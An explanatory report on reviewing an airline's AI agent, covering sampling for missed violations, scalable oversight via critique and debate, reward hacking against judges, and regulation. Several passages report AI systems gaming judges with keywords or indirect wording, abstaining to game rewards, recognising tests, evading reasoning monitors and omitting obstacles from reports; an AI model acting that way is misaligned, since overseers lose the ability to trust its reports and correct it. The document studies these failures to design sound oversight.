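Reading all 100,000 of the airline's monthly conversations at three minutes each takes 5,000 hours, the work of more than 30 full-time reviewers. Reading only the 1,226 the automated judge flags takes 61 hours, less than half of one reviewer's month. But the judge in this example misses 170 of the month's 1,000 violations, and reviewers will see none of those unless they also read some of the conversations the judge passed.

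The 170 misses are among 98,774 unflagged conversations, or about one in 580. Reviewers would have to spend 87 hours reading about 1,740 of these conversations, chosen at random, to expect to find three misses. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one miss, so it is a reasonable test of whether the judge misses anything at this rate, but it estimates the number of misses poorly. If reviewers found exactly three, the judge could plausibly have missed from 35 to 500 violations that month.

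Checking for violations the judge missed also takes more reading as the agent improves. If only one conversation in 400 breaks the policy, the judge misses about 42 violations a month, and reviewers would have to read about 7,000 unflagged conversations to expect to find three of them.

The airline can save time if it knows where violations tend to occur. Suppose a tenth of the conversations concern refunds and contain 80% of the violations. Reviewers would then need to read only about 220 unflagged refund conversations, or 11 hours' worth, to expect to find three missed violations. They should still read some of the other conversations, because the agent may also promise a refund in a conversation about lost baggage.

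### What happened when output doubled

If a company does not decide what its reviewers may skip, everything can get less review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer got merged. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44 changes a month, up from 21. The total number of changes had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

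The company closed the gap mostly with automated review, which rose from covering about 19% of changes to about 84%. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%. Because the total number of changes had tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

The share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. It seems unlikely that reviewers with twice the load were reading everything as closely as before, though someone can read a change carefully and have nothing to say about it.

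The share of changes that reversed earlier ones declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage, because these measures miss many defects and incidents. A similar measure would be even weaker evidence for the airline, because developers often notice when code stops working, whereas a customer who receives a refund that policy forbids has no reason to complain.

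The company's target was based on the number of merged changes, so it reflected the faster output but not the less thorough review. The researchers recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can be merged without human review.

### Four ways to use the reviewers' time

The airline has four basic options, which it can combine. The table is based on the earlier assumption that refund conversations make up a tenth of the total and contain 800 of the 1,000 violations.

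| Arrangement | Reading time per month | Violations that reach a reviewer | Who waits for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approve everything | 5,000 hours | 1,000 | Every customer |
| People approve refund conversations | 500 hours | 800 | One customer in 10 |
| Judge reads everything, people check its flags before the reply goes out | 61 hours | 830 | One customer in about 80 |
| People read 1,740 random conversations afterwards | 87 hours | About 17 | Nobody |

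Reviewing every conversation doesn't necessarily catch more violations than reviewing only the flagged ones. People tend to miss more when violations are rare, and only 1% of all conversations contain one, compared with 68% of flagged conversations. At the miss rates of the radiologists described earlier (30% in normal work and 12% when half of the cases had cancer), reviewers who read everything would catch 700 violations, while those who read only the flagged conversations would catch about 730 in a small fraction of the time. The radiologists' rates may not carry over to policy checking.

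A gate also takes more staff time than the reading alone. If customers write at all hours, keeping one reviewer on duty takes 720 hours in a 30-day month, even though reading the flagged replies takes only 61. The airline could instead block flagged replies automatically, have the agent tell the customer that a colleague will answer in the morning, and let a day shift clear the queue. About a third of those customers would be waiting because of a false alarm.

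The random sample finds only 17 violations and stops none, but it can reveal violations that the other arrangements miss, including those in conversations that nobody considered risky. The airline could therefore run the judge on every conversation, have people check the flags, and add the random sample of unflagged conversations. Together these take about 148 hours a month, roughly one full-time job, not counting evening and weekend cover.

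### Which harms cannot wait?

The airline needs to check replies for passengers' travel plans before sending them, even if the agent almost never discloses them, because it can't undo telling a violent former partner which flight a passenger is on. Most mistaken refund promises can wait until the next morning, when the airline can correct them by apologizing or paying a refund it didn't owe.

Risk tiers assign each kind of output a level of review before anyone has read it. In *Where in the Loop?*, Holmes (2025) argues that people should check the decisions where mistakes have the most serious ethical or legal consequences, such as closing a case or making an exception in sanctions screening. Her employer, EQS Group, sells compliance software, so it benefits if customers accept that AI can do the rest. EQS tested six models on 120 compliance tasks. Accuracy was routinely above 90% on rule-based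 work such as classifying policies, but ranged from 28% to 88% on data analysis.

These results show where mistakes are likely, but not how much harm they would do. A rule about disclosing travel plans may be easy to apply, but an agent that breaks it may still do serious harm. The airline needs to sort its rules by both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.

A company can also reduce risk by limiting what the AI may do. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to Medical Economics (2026), the pilot covers only patients with chronic conditions who are stable on their current treatment. It excludes new diagnoses, higher-risk drugs and drugs that need regular laboratory tests, and the AI must pass some cases to a physician.

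### Letting the judge ask for help

The automated judge can also refer cases it is unsure about to a person. This requires a measure of confidence and a threshold below which the person decides. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduces a way to set the threshold so that people will agree with a chosen share of the verdicts the judge does give.

Their judges compared two chatbot answers or two summaries and chose the better one. To measure confidence, the researchers showed a model a few example judgements, had it predict the preference, and repeated this with up to five different sets of examples. They treated confidence as high when the predictions agreed.

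They then set the threshold using about 500 cases that people had already judged. They started with the strictest threshold and loosened it in steps. At each step, they calculated the highest plausible value for the true rate of disagreement with people, and they stopped before that value exceeded the limit. A small, cheap model judged each case first. If it wasn't confident enough, the case went to a stronger model, and if the strongest model wasn't confident either, the system gave no verdict.

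On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With the target set at 85%, the system judged 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 repeated trials. GPT-4 handled only 17.5% of the cases that received a verdict. When the researchers skipped the safety margin and set the threshold where GPT-4 just met the target on the 500 cases, GPT-4 met the target in only 54% of trials. The guarantee depends on the margin, but with it the system left 37% of cases undecided, which would be 37,000 conversations a month at the airline.

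The airline would also need a different target, since a judge that passed everything would agree with a perfect expert on 99% of conversations. A more useful guarantee would limit the share of violations among the conversations that the judge passes, but 500 labels are too few. Even if the judge confidently passed all 500 and an expert found no violation in them, the same 90% guarantee would only limit the violation rate to below 0.46%. That would allow about 450 missed violations a month, far more than the 170 that the judge actually misses.

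### Dividing cases between people and AI

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler rule at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. An AI with a search engine checked each of 1,918 sentences 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable answers that agreed with the majority. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers used the majority verdict of paid online raters instead of the AI's.

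| Who decided | Correct on the 280 | Correct on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People alone | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 84.5% | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they improved the result because they were more accurate where the AI was unsure. The measured gain may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same sentences to choose the threshold and to measure the gain.

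The AI's evidence probably accounts for only part of the difference between the last two rows. The raters who saw the evidence worked later, when many may have had practice, and unassisted raters also improved over time. In a fairer comparison of groups working at the same time, individual raters were right about 73% of the time with the evidence and 69% without it. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. In a final round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

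For the airline, the biggest problem is mistakes the AI makes confidently. The AI in the study made about 236 mistakes, but only about 111 were among the 280 sentences sent to people. People never reviewed the other 125 because the AI was confident about them. Sending on the same share of cases, about 15%, would also give the airline's reviewers 14,600 conversations a month, or 730 hours of reading. The study used several raters per sentence, and doing the same would multiply the airline's cost.

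Two follow-up studies, both co-authored by Jain, found that this approach often fails on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) included questions about long documents, specialist knowledge and deception. Dividing the cases by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

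Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. People and Claude Sonnet were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all the questions, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have been right 78% of the time. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen in hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of people or the model alone, whichever was better.

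Sonnet's confidence scores helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but not reliably enough. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, its stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that are hard for models, so a judge with a clear refund rule might do better.

The airline can find out by checking whether the misses in its random sample cluster among the conversations the judge passed with less confidence. If they do, people should read those conversations first. If not, reading them is no better than reading random ones. At three misses a month, the airline would need to combine several months of samples or use known violations from earlier reviews.

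### Could the first 500 cases reveal a rare error?

An organisation can also start with full review and reduce it as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for topical acne treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

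The table shows the chance that the reviewed cases include at least one error. The chance that a physician notices it is lower.

| True error rate | First 100 cases | First 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The first stage is therefore good at finding common faults, such as routine dosing mistakes, but it would probably miss an error that affects one patient in a thousand. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 cases with no errors, and 0.6% after 500. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends the same rule for deciding when a task no longer needs review, so an organisation that can accept one error in 1,000 would need about 3,000 checks with no errors.

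The weekly sample adds evidence slowly. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week, they would see about 1,000 more in a year, and their chance of having seen an error that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions would rise to about 78%. If Nolla changed its AI during that time, the earlier cases would be weaker evidence about the new version. In the meantime, patients' main protection against rare errors is that the AI can prescribe only acne treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm most mistakes can do.

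Utah leaves most of this work to the company, Nolla. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months, makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring, and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. It also states that it is not an endorsement by Utah.

Doctronic's renewal pilot has a larger first stage. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, describes physicians checking the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a random sample of about 10%. (Stanford FSI's summary, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, instead gives 250 patients, then 1,000 more after the fact.) Counting each class separately is sensible, because a system that handles blood-pressure drugs well may still make mistakes with antidepressants.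 But 250 renewals without an error would only show that the error rate in that class is below about 1.2%.

Early results from Doctronic show what a first stage can find. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and a disagreement doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. Still, a 9% disagreement rate is high enough to show up clearly within 100 recommendations. A stage therefore needs a pass mark as well as a number of cases, or a system could move on to lighter review simply by being used often enough.

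Good early results may also make later reviewers less careful. *Counting the Bandages* simulated a review task in which some reviewers were led to expect errors in 3% of drafts when the true rate was 30%. They looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Reviewers who knew the true rate always looked something up, and no wrong figures reached the client. Physicians who know that the first 100 prescriptions were fine may likewise check the next 400 less closely, which would make a clean result from those 400 weaker evidence than the table suggests.

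## What happens when the work is too hard for the judge, or is trained against it?

Anyone with the fare conditions can check whether a sentence promises a refund they don't allow, but some of the airline's work is harder to judge. Suppose a customer has flown the first leg of a four-leg ticket on two airlines, and the agent calculates that the unused part is worth $212. A supervisor with three minutes to check that figure can't tell whether it follows the fare conditions, and will probably approve it because it looks reasonable.

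AI developers have the same problem when they ask people to rate answers that those people couldn't have produced themselves. They call the search for a solution scalable oversight. Most proposed solutions use more AI. A second model can criticise the work, two models can argue about it in front of the judge, or a model can split it into parts small enough to check.

### Critiques from a second model

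A critique gives the supervisor something specific to check. If a critic reports that the agent subtracted the airport tax twice, the supervisor can look for two subtractions instead of redoing the whole calculation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research from 2022 and 2024 in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, and adds that critics can also invent problems.

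Invented problems would take up a lot of supervisors' time at the airline because real violations are rare. If a critic invented a problem in 2% of the 99,000 compliant conversations each month, supervisors would have to dismiss 1,980 false criticisms, about twice the number of real violations. Some are easy to dismiss, such as a complaint about a subtraction that isn't there. But a supervisor who can't follow the calculation may not be able to tell a good criticism from a bad one, and automation bias makes it tempting to accept either.

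### Debate between two models

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable models argue for different answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who picks the winner. The method depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. At the airline, one model would defend the $212, the other would argue for a different sum, and each would point out the weakest step in the other's calculation.

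Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and ten little-known topics in science and technology. In the main experiment, each person chose which of two statements was correct, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the answers, correct or not, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

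Debate therefore seems to move people toward the right answer, but it didn't make them reliable. The percentages correspond to 38 and 53 of 92 people, so the true accuracy after a debate could plausibly be between 48% and 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected from random guessing. The gap between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

Pooling people's verdicts helped more. When the researchers combined several people's answers after the debate and gave more weight to confident people, accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 45.8% for the same groups before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. If the airline wants several supervisors to judge a difficult refund, it can collect their verdicts separately without holding a meeting.

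AI judges gained much less from debate than people did:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and the small Gemma model's loss were statistically clear. The comparison with people is not quite fair, because most of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly and had little room to improve. The comparison still shows that an organisation can't assume a method that helps its staff will also help its automated judge.

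The debaters also need to know something the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and report that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, but didn't consistently beat asking the judge without a debate when everyone had the same information. For the ordinary refund rule, the airline would do better to give the judge the fare conditions than to stage a debate about them.

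### Persuasive arguments and confident judges

A debater can win by being persuasive as well as by being right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI debate about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. The judges had not read the story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use a rhetorical technique, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy, while keeping to the facts of the story.

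The techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers applied them equally often to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect, so which side was right does not explain the shift. They could not show an effect for any single technique, because too few people saw each one.

Ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had pushed none the other way. But training debaters to win will select persuasive arguments in much the same way.

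The two studies give conflicting evidence about how far to trust a confident judge. In Carro's study, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in that analysis. In Liu's, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Liu and colleagues asked for confidence only once, after the verdict, so their study can't show that reading the debate made people more confident. Still, their result is a reason not to let a supervisor's certainty settle a difficult case unless the airline has checked how often its supervisors are right when they feel certain.

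A method that works now may stop working as the AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 comparison of oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI, oversight succeeded most often in debate. In all four games, success became less likely as the AI grew stronger.

### Splitting the work into checkable parts

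The airline could also split the check of the $212 into separate questions. Which legs did the customer not fly? What did she pay for each? Which taxes are refundable? Is the total right? Code can check the total, and a supervisor can answer most of the others by looking up one record.

The evidence for this approach is less direct. Peng and colleagues found that automated judges of coding traces were more accurate when they checked one requirement at a time than when they checked four or five. Jain and colleagues had raters check single sentences, but did not compare this with checking whole answers. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made those raters more likely to accept its mistakes, which is a reason to prefer parts a reviewer can verify over parts that only explain the AI's view.

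Splitting also multiplies false alarms. Suppose the airline divides each calculation into 20 parts and the judge wrongly flags 2% of correct parts. If the mistakes are unrelated, the share of correct calculations with at least one false flag is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The judge would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05% per part to keep the overall rate at 1%. Some violations, such as offering a second goodwill voucher, also can't be seen when the parts are judged separately, so someone still has to check how the parts fit together.

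### Why training on verdicts changes what they mean

Suppose the airline now starts trying to improve the agent by retraining it each month on replies that the judge passed. The agent learns to write whatever the judge passes, including violations that the judge tends to miss.

AI developers know this problem from training chatbots on human approval. Having a person rate every answer during training would be too slow, so people compare a limited number of answers instead. A second model, called a reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to raise the predicted score. The reward model sometimes scores answers higher than people would, and training makes those answers more common along with the good ones.

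In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of optimising against an imperfect reward model, using a stronger reward model as the standard of real quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that they found such optimisation can eventually make performance worse by that standard. This happened both when they trained the AI model and when they left it unchanged, generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between the predicted and real scores grew predictably with the amount of optimisation.

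Later work found that this decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes research by Khalaf and colleagues from 2025 in which real quality can keep improving, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. The paper gives a simple example of a harmless error:

judge's score = true score + c

If the error c is the same for every answer, the judge's scores are all wrong but they still rank the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no damage. Errors do damage when they favour a kind of answer that the system can learn to produce.

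The airline's judge probably makes errors of the second kind. Suppose it catches 95% of forbidden promises that the agent states plainly but only 15% of those that it words indirectly. In an invented but plausible case, retraining removes nine tenths of the plain promises while indirect ones become more common:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Plain promises | 850 | 85 |
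| Indirect promises | 150 | 400 |
| All violations | 1,000 | 485 |
| Violations flagged | 830 | 141 |
| Violations missed | 170 | 344 |

Retraining has halved the violations, but the number the judge flags has fallen by 83% and the number it misses has doubled. The judge's sensitivity has dropped from 83% to 29%, although nobody has changed the judge. If the airline still used the old sensitivity to correct its count, it would estimate 170 violations instead of 485.

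Staff can cause a milder version of this problem without training anything. Suppose they try 20 prompts for the agent, test each on 2,000 different conversations, and keep the one with the fewest flags. If all 20 prompts are equally good and the judge flags 1% of conversations, each prompt should get about 20 flags, but the luckiest will get about 12, making it look 40% better than average by chance alone. Testing the winner on new conversations would show whether its low count was luck. But if a prompt won because it leads the agent to word its promises indirectly, the new test wouldn't reveal this, since the same judge would miss those promises again.

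### Systems that learned what passes

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an AI optimiser that rewrote another system's prompt to raise its scores. One of the scores came from a judge that compared the system's explanations with the expected ones. The optimiser detected that the judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, and changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a stock passage full of them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives figures for what appears to be the same incident. The explanation score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

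That paper also describes an incident more worrying for policy checking, in which optimising against partly corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules. An airline that lets software tune its agent's prompt should therefore have a person approve any rule deletion, however much the score improves.

People who tune the judge itself can make a similar mistake. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the researchers adjusted a judge's prompt until it matched human labels on 80% of a 15-item subset. It matched only 51.9% of the labels on the full set of 54 items. If the full set includes those 15, the judge matched about 41% of the labels on the items not used for tuning.

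A system can also raise its score by avoiding commitment. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal model trained to produce the surface features of good reasoning. On 84 cases kept out of training, those features increased but the answers became less accurate. The paper proves that if the reward counts only surface features and doesn't penalize abstaining, the best strategy is never to commit to an answer. The diagnostic score the researchers built to detect this problem was also gamed.

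An agent could use the same strategy with the airline's refund rule. If it answers every refund question with a link to the website, it will never make a forbidden promise. Its compliance record would be perfect, but a growing number of customers would have no answer. The airline should therefore count both the refund questions the agent settles and the violations it commits.

### Keeping a measure that training cannot reach

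Updating the judge helps for a while. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round brings a smaller gain. The airline could update its judge's instructions to include the indirect promises that experts find, but it would then have to look for whatever wording the agent learned next.

Measuring progress with something other than the training signal also helps. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that raises the score used in training while lowering the score the researchers care about, so the experiment needs both scores. GPT-5-mini produced the training score, and the stronger GPT-5 did most of the other measurement. For one task, the researchers also removed the model's commentary before the judge read its solution, so that it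 couldn't influence the verdict.

A second model may share the first one's errors, so the airline needs some expert labels that are never used in training. If experts keep finding violations at the same rate while the judge finds fewer, the agent is probably learning the judge's weaknesses. Mishra and colleagues had a separate check written in code, which let them discover in the same way that their auditor had learned to trigger false flags.

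Debate might make training itself safer, but early results are mixed. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. In another study they cite, by Wells and colleagues, debate training improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### Does the agent behave differently during a test?

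A developer or an airline often tests an agent on staged cases before release. The results apply to real customers only if the agent behaves the same way with them, and recent models often recognise a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), compares GPT-6.2 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The two performed about equally well on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested.

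Mowshowitz argues that tests will become more misleading as models recognise more of them, so an unchanged score could mean that the behaviour of OpenAI's models is getting worse. That worry is reasonable, but signs that a model knew it was being tested don't show how it would have behaved otherwise. To find that out, researchers have to remove the awareness and see how the model's behaviour changes.

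Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising a test. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its good results. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment in which covert behaviour increased after researchers removed the model's reasoning about being evaluated.

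A judge that reads a model's written reasoning will notice only some of this. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task. The company considers it harmless on its own, but warns that a model may stop writing it down as training continues. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accepts that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

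More realistic tests make models less likely to show awareness of being tested. Anthropic rewrote the scenarios in Petri, its software for testing models in staged conversations, and added a filter to screen out implausible ones. Both changes made this less common across the ten models tested.

The airline has an easier option, because it can judge real conversations. An agent talking to a real customer has no staged scenario to recognise, as long as nothing it sees depends on whether someone will read the conversation later. The airline can also compare live conversations with staged ones. If experts find violations in 0.2% of staged conversations and 1% of live ones, the staged result is a poor guide to the live rate. But the gap wouldn't prove that the agent had recognised the tests, because real customers may make more difficult requests.

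The judge should also compare the newest models' final reports with the tool results, because both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

### The same failures in other kinds of oversight

Other arrangements that depend on judges share many of these weaknesses. In the table, "direct" means that someone observed the failure in that arrangement, "indirect" means that researchers observed it in a similar task, and "expected" means that it would follow from how the arrangement works. The evidence is weakest for financial audits, because none of it comes from audits themselves. Similar failures are still likely there, since auditors check samples and rely heavily on records that the client supplies.

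| Failure | Policy review | Human feedback in training | Safety testing before release | Financial audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed rare cases | Indirect: radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Deference | Indirect: doctors and teachers followed wrong AI advice | Indirect: an AI's verdict misled fact-checkers (Jain and colleagues) | Expected | Expected |
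| Shared errors | Direct: testers caught few of the commands that Anthropic's judge missed | Indirect: the same rhetoric swayed many debate judges (Liu and colleagues) | Indirect: nine models made overlapping errors in a language test (Kohli) | Expected |
| Training to the judge | Direct: an auditor learned to trigger false flags (Mishra and colleagues) | Direct: over-optimised reward models (Gao, Schulman and Hilton) | Indirect: Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests grew during training (Transformer) | Expected |
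| Evidence the judge cannot see | Direct: file names hid who was allowed to read a document (Wu and Gong) | Expected | Direct: GPT-6.2 Astra evaded some monitors of its reasoning (Mowshowitz) | Indirect: assessors of AI security lacked files that existed (Bhaladhare) |

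## What must an organisation show before the review counts as a working control?

An airline that reviews its AI agent's replies must show that supervisors recognise forbidden promises, stop them in time and let compliant replies through. It can easily produce a written procedure, training certificates and a supervisor's name beside every approved reply, but these show only that the review takes place. The law on AI oversight mostly leaves organisations to work out how to show that the review works. Financial auditors have more experience with this problem, because many of the controls they test consist of a manager checking whether figures seem right.

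### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's human oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that organisations use for hiring or credit scoring. The airline's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but a system that ranked the airline's job applicants probably would be. Adding a reviewer doesn't take a system out of this category, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines.

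According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, the company that develops the system, must enable the people who oversee it to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

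According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use such systems (deployers) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if it seems to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Lawmakers attributed the delay partly to late technical standards. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

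Neither article states how many errors an overseer must catch. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain only which systems count as high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant. The privacy association IAPP describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

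Langer and colleagues contrast checklists with tests of whether overseers catch errors. The table applies both approaches to Article 14. The checklist items about training, automation bias and the stop button come from their work, and the rest are illustrations.

| Overseers must be able to | Checklist item | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | They have attended training | They pick out cases that the system tends to get wrong |
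| Stay aware of automation bias | Someone has told them about it | They reject wrong verdicts that appear on their screens |
| Interpret the output | They have a manual | They can explain what a "complies" verdict doesn't cover |
| Override the output | The screen has a "reject" button | They reject a bad reply and it stays unsent |
| Stop the system | A stop button exists | Someone presses it in a drill and the system halts safely |

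A company could satisfy every item in the middle column and still have reviewers who approve everything. Telling people about automation bias is an especially weak safeguard, since clinicians have followed wrong advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable.

Langer and colleagues accept that tests cost more, need specialists and may not carry over from one workplace to another. They suggest adding a test where a checklist gives no clear answer. The cost seems manageable for the airline because it can test supervisors during their normal work instead of running a separate study.

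### What the UK regulator expects

On its *Human review* page, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks an organisation to write down how it will sample the AI's decisions, how many it will check, what accuracy it is aiming for and how much error it will tolerate. The organisation should also log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reason, and report its test results to senior management. Reviewers should have a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior decisions.

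The ICO leaves the organisation to set the numbers. The airline might decide that supervisors must catch at least 80% of forbidden promises and wrongly block no more than 5% of compliant replies. It can then work out a manageable caseload from the time each review takes. At three minutes a conversation, a supervisor who reads for seven hours can review 140. A supervisor who has to review 400 in the same time has about a minute for each.

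Human involvement also affects which rules apply to a decision. In the UK, a decision counts as solely automated if no person had a meaningful part in it. The organisation must provide extra safeguards if such a decision has legal or similarly serious effects, as refusing someone credit does. (UK law has allowed these decisions more freely since February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.) A company that wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has a reason to add a nominal reviewer at the end of the process.

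The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is meant to rule out that option. It requires the reviewer to consider the relevant data, understand the system, have the authority to change the decision, and act before the organisation applies it. Ad hoc spot checks aren't enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. If an employer reviews one in twenty of the applications that its AI rejects, it can use that sample to estimate the AI's error rate, but the other nineteen rejections are still solely automated. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the final guidance as forthcoming.

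Organisations seem to fall short of even the existing expectations. The ICO examined how more than 30 employers used AI in recruitment and, according to the law firm A&O Shearman, found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also cites evidence that organisations are inconsistent about meaningful human involvement.

### How auditors test somebody's judgement

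The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies. Its *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) explains how auditors should test a "management review control", such as a manager's monthly comparison of actual costs with the budget. In the PCAOB's view, a signature on such a review gives, by itself, "little or no evidence" that the control is effective.

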